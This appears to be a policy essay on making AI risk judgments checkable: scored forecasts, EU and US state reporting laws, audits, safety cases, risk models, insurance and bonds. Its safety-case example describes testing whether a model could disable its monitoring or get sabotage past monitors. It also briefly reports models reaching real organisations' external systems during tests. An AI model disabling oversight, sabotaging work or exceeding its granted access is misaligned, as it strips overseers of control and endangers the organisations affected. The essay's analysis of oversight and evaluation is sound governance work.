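Suppose an evaluator says there is a 30% chance that attackers will get past a model's filters within six months and cause serious harm. The developer improves the filters, and no such harm occurs. The evaluator's forecast was the most useful in the report, but it gets a Brier score of 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0001 for a complacent colleague who said 1%. An evaluator who expects this may well give a lower probability next time.

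The usual remedy is to make two conditional forecasts before the decision, for example 30% if the developer leaves the filters alone and 2% if it improves them. The organiser scores the forecast whose condition comes true and cancels the other. The evaluator in the example would get a score of 0.0004, and the warning would not count as a false alarm.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if it persuades the developer to prevent the condition. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a 30% chance of harm if the developer does nothing, and the developer acts in response. Nobody can then check the 30%, so the evaluator could exaggerate it without penalty. The evaluator might even gain from doing so, because acting makes outcomes safer and more predictable, which improves its scores.

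Testing can recover some of the missing evidence. The developer could keep a copy of the model with the old filters in a sealed environment and pay people to attack it, which would at least show whether the filters were as weak as the evaluator thought. If there were ten minor weaknesses, the developer could also fix five at random immediately and the other five a month later, which would make it possible to grade the evaluator's forecasts for the delayed five. No sensible developer would delay fixing a safeguard against catastrophe, so the most important forecasts will remain the hardest to check.

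## Can reporting rules, audits and law require commitment?

No law or code now in force requires an AI developer to publish a probability that others could score against the outcome, or to say publicly what result would prove its conclusion wrong. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require large developers to summarise their assessments and follow their own rules.

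| Instrument | What the developer must state | Who checks | What happens if a risk judgment proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words, and the conditions that would undermine its case | The EU's AI Office | The developer updates its report, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of its risk assessments and their results | The Attorney General | Nothing, if the judgment was honest and reasonable; otherwise a penalty of up to $1 million |
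| New York RAISE Act | The same | A new office in the state's financial services department | Nothing, if the judgment was honest and reasonable |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | An independent auditor each year from 2028, and the Attorney General | Nothing, if the judgment was honest and reasonable; otherwise up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Companies may choose another, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to demand information and recall models were due to start on 2 August 2026.

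A company that has signed the code gives the AI Office a model report before selling a model. The report must contain "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report.

This is nearly a requirement for falsification conditions, but the code also accepts conditions that only describe when a company's argument would stop applying, like most of those Anthropic listed in February. One example would be "Our case would no longer hold if we gave the model new tools". A much better condition would be "Our case would no longer hold if paid attackers got weapon instructions past the filters within 40 hours", because that could happen to the model the company has already assessed.

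The code also lists serious incidents and near misses involving the model "or a similar model" as grounds for an update, and this ground is harder to avoid. An incident like the one with Mythos 5 in the British test could therefore oblige a company to reconsider its report on an older model even if no one had proved that report wrong.

Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the code lets them do it in words. One of its examples is a risk score of "moderate", and another combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The code also offers a numerical format, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but a company that doesn't want its estimates graded can use words instead. The AI Office could fix much of this problem by asking companies to state the numerical range each word covers.

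The code's best source of scorable judgments is a different document, the safety framework that each signatory must adopt. For most risks, the company has to define measurable tiers of danger and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A statement such as "a 50% chance by June 2027, and 80% by the end of the year" can be scored, but a range with no probability attached, such as "one to three years", is much harder to score.

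The code also gives companies a reason to track how accurate their forecasts are. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible errors, and one of the code's examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose last five forecasts of its models' abilities were all too low should therefore leave a wider margin for the next one, but it can only know they were too low if it wrote them down in a form that somebody could check.

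The public will see only a summary of the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office gets the whole report, apart from anything that national security laws require the company to remove, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company could therefore state a precise condition in its report to the AI Office but publish only a word such as "moderate".

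So a lot depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to notice when a condition has been met. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting doubted that it did. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and said the existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

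Outside evaluators may help. The code's signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than the ones METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic could have vetoed those reviews. But the code doesn't guarantee that evaluators will see the conditions in the model report.

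### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes a "very light-touch approach", according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. It requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they define the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, so the single word "low" could apparently be enough for the results.

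New York's law is nearly the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. The wording differs slightly. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law requires them to describe how they approach it. An official could use "in detail" to demand more than a sentence on thresholds, but the phrase doesn't require developers to state a probability.

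The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of these duties and adds that the summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to collect and compare ratings from many developers, but not to find out what a developer means by "low".

The three laws could still help people grade forecasts, because they require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If a developer had forecast a 2% chance of such an incident, state officials would have a record of whether it happened.

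These records have two problems. First, the definition of a critical incident is narrow, covering only deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase such a risk. Anthropic's models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests, but that might not qualify. Second, the states will publish only anonymised totals, so the public couldn't use them to grade a particular company.

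The reports that large developers send to the states may be a better place for forecasts. All three laws require them to summarize the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default, and exempt these summaries from public records laws. A legislature could require each summary to include a few probability forecasts for the next six months. The agency could later publish each developer's average accuracy score without revealing the questions. Developers would have less reason to fear bad press, and officials would learn whose judgment to trust.

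### What will the Illinois auditors check?

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires an annual audit, starting in 2028, that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification.

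In the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's transparency requirements. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

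One of those requirements is that the developer follow its own framework. An auditor can easily check this if the developer has promised to run a certain test before every release, but has nothing to check if the developer has said only that it "may consider" a pause.

Audits could therefore make vague frameworks more attractive. Suppose a developer makes 40 precise promises and has a 2% chance of missing each one in a given year. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A competitor with five vague promises would probably have a perfect record. The bill reduces this effect by limiting audits to substantial compliance and material deviations. A legislature could do more by setting a minimum number of testable promises, so that no developer could gain by making none.

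The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a "low" rating was correct, but it does have to check compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this ban seriously would compare the published rating with internal documents and ask the company to explain any difference. This comparison may be the most valuable part of the audit, though the bill doesn't explicitly require it.

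The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, which has defined levels of assurance. A full audit gives "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material errors. A more limited review usually ends with a statement that the reviewer found nothing to suggest such errors. An auditor can also qualify its opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. Investors know roughly what each means because the profession has agreed on the definitions. AI evaluators have no shared definitions, so a reader can't tell how much checking METR did before writing "agree" in a review.

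Defined opinions can also be uninformative. Nearly all large listed companies get the favourable one, in almost the same words each year, so investors learn little from it about how the companies differ. How much a favourable opinion reveals depends on the auditor's willingness to fail somebody. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of AI developers have seriously inadequate controls, and that every developer with adequate controls passes its audit.

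| Share of inadequate developers that pass | Chance that a developer that passed is inadequate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 2.2% |

If auditors pass most of the inadequate developers, an official who reads "substantially complied" has learned almost nothing.

In 2017, American audit regulators adopted a rule requiring many auditors to describe the matters that were hardest to judge, to make audit opinions more informative. AI auditors could adopt a similar rule requiring each to state, alongside the standard opinion, which claims its conclusion most depended on and what finding would have reversed it. An auditor couldn't easily copy this from last year's report, because the models and the evidence would have changed.

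### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. For example, a developer might argue that its staff can safely use a hypothetical Model A.

- Model A can't switch off the software that monitors it. The evidence is that 200 attempts failed.
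- The monitoring would catch sabotage. The evidence is that it caught 58 of 60 planted attempts, and the assumption is that real sabotage would look like the planted kind.
- Staff would respond before serious harm occurred. The evidence is that they responded within ten minutes in each of four drills.

A critic can challenge any part of the argument. If an outside team plants 20 new attempts and 12 get past the monitoring, the developer has to repair the argument or withdraw it. A developer that had published only a risk rating of "very low" could reply that the rating already allowed for some failures. But the overall claim remains vague until the developer says how much risk it considers "safe enough".

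OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. In August, after an unreleased model got into external systems during a test, the company had admitted that its safety rules were outdated (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A written case should make it harder for reviewers to approve a model on a general impression. But OpenAI adopted the practice voluntarily and can change it, and the public can hold the company to its arguments only if the company publishes them.

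Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is missing or inadequate, they think development should stop. Developers could still run tests that rest on doubtful assumptions, but they couldn't cite the results as evidence of safety.

Barnett and Thiergart's rule would make vagueness a disadvantage, because a developer that couldn't explain its reasoning would have to wait. To predict that the next model will be safe, a developer has to assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for evaluators to notice. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify this assumption robustly. Taken literally, their rule is so strict that it would probably halt work on the most advanced models now. Some people would welcome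 that, but reviewers would be under enormous pressure to accept weak justifications. The rule also requires the assumptions to hold with "very high probability", and a developer and a regulator would need to put a number on that before they could agree on whether it had been met.

### Putting numbers into a risk model

A numerical risk model divides the path to harm into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI published the framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, neither of which requires the company to publish these estimates as numbers. Anthropic's August 2026 formula for misalignment has the structure of a numerical model, but the company gave most of its values in words.

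A hypothetical model of AI-assisted hacking shows what numerical estimates would add to an evaluation report. The author is 90% sure that each range contains the true value.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks per year in which the attackers use the model | 100 | 400 |
| Increase in their chance of success because of the model | 0.2 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Damage from each successful attack | $20 million | $200 million |

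Multiplying the three low values gives $4 million of extra damage a year, and multiplying the three high values gives $2.4 billion. That range is far too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest together. Modellers usually have a computer pick a random value for each input, multiply the three, and repeat this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate is about $98 million, with a 90% range from $15 million to $660 million. The average is higher, at about $190 million, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. An official deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost should generally use the average.

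The largest source of uncertainty in the model is the increase in the attackers' success rate, which accounts for about half of the estimate's spread on a logarithmic scale. A trial that measured this increase would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on the number of attacks would. Readers could not have learned this from a report that rated all three inputs "moderate".

For AI, many of the calculation's inputs are guesses, which limits its accuracy. Ten experts might agree that a model adds one percentage point because they have all read the same test results. The inputs may also be correlated. If a model makes hacking easier, more people will probably try it. High values for the first two inputs would then tend to occur together, and the true range would be wider than the calculation suggests.

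A more basic problem is that a model can leave out paths to harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A model built from three known kinds of attack includes no risk from a fourth that nobody thought of. The author can add an allowance for unknown paths, but it will be the least supported number in the model and, for a catastrophe, may be the most important.

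These are good reasons to distrust the total, but a rating of "low" has the same weaknesses. With numbers, a critic can at least replace 3 percentage points with 10 and see how the total changes. Critics can also check some inputs within months, such as the number of attacks in which investigators find that the attackers used the model. It would be sensible to require developers to publish the inputs before requiring a total.

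### Registering interpretations and narrowing claims

STREAM already gives credit to developers that send their interpretations to a credible third party before a test. A law could make this compulsory. The developer would submit a short document stating which scores would lead to which conclusions, and the Illinois auditor or the EU's AI Office could keep it confidential. After the test, that body would publish one sentence saying whether the developer followed its plan, with any reasons for departing from it.

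The main difficulty is timing. Developers test early versions of a model throughout training, so they may have a good idea of the final score by the time they register an interpretation. A developer that expects a score of 62% can set its threshold at 65%. The rule would work better if developers had to register before the main training run, or if the third party held back some of the test questions. It should also let developers change the plan openly, since Anthropic reasonably complained that fixed tests became outdated too quickly.

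Scientific conferences could also set rules. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and the main uncertainties. The conclusions authors may draw would then depend on who can see the evidence.

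| Who can check the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone, because the authors publish enough to repeat the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Nobody outside | Background only, and not that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The last row is the best part of the proposal because it deals with secrecy without anyone having to assume bad faith. Authors with a real security reason to withhold evidence could do so, but they would have to give up the reassuring conclusion. The rule would cover any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, so authors couldn't escape it by leaving the conclusion out of the abstract.

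The rule would not cover the most influential documents, system cards, because developers publish them on their own websites rather than through conferences. It also addresses only whether others can check the evidence, so a repeatable test could still support a conclusion as vague as "limited risk". A regulator could still apply the principle by disregarding any reassuring claim that no outsider has been able to examine.

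### Protecting honest estimates

The good-faith exceptions in the three state laws protect developers only from those laws' own penalties for false statements. The Illinois bill gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, so victims' lawyers could still use a published estimate against the developer. A legislature could prevent this by barring courts from treating an honest estimate as evidence of negligence.

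Since 1995, American securities law has protected many of the forecasts that companies give investors, provided that they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Critics have long complained that companies respond with pages of standard warnings. An AI law that protected every statement about risk would probably have the same result.

The protection should therefore cover only judgments that somebody can grade. A developer would qualify if it named the event, gave a date and a probability or probability range, and deposited its reasoning with a third party beforehand. A risk estimate of "very low" would get no protection. Victims could still sue over the accident and over careless safeguards, so a company couldn't publish "30%", release the model and escape responsibility.

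Even a well-designed rule would remove only part of the incentive to be vague. In the invented payoff table, a developer that had published "2%" received six more units of blame after an accident than one that had written "very low". If two of those units came from lawsuits and four from bad publicity, legal protection would remove only the two, and vague wording would still be safer. To offset the rest, the law would have to add a benefit, such as faster review for developers that publish gradable estimates.

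### Putting money behind a judgment

Insurance would involve a party that loses money if it underestimates the risk. If a developer believes it has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage, it should expect to pay about $1 million a year for cover, plus the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that thinks the chance is 2% will ask for at least $20 million a year. Officials could see from the gap that the two disagree, even if the developer had published only the word "low".

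But insurers have little data on AI accidents and might charge too little for decades before a rare disaster revealed the mistake. They might also refuse to cover the worst cases or limit what they pay. Premiums would then not reflect the dangers that concern officials most.

A bond could reveal a developer's own belief more directly. Suppose a regulator lets every developer choose between paying a $500,000 fee and posting a $50 million bond, which the developer loses if its model causes a defined incident within a year. The bond's expected cost is $50 million times the developer's estimate of the probability of an incident. A developer that cares only about expected cost will choose the bond if its estimate is below 1% and the fee if it is above. The regulator could add further options to narrow the range of possible estimates.

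In practice, developers would also care about looking safe. A developer that believes the chance is 3% would expect to lose $1.5 million on the bond, so it could imitate a safer competitor for only $1 million more than the fee. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that for the publicity. If the regulator multiplied both amounts by 100, the imitation would cost $100 million more than the fee. Bonds that large would exclude smaller developers unless the regulator scaled them to revenue.

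Putting money at stake also gives a developer a reason to hide incidents, so an outsider would need access to its logs. Another limit is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1% of the harm, and a bond would hardly change its incentives. Bonds and insurance work best for incidents large enough to matter but small enough for the company to survive, such as a $50 million break-in.
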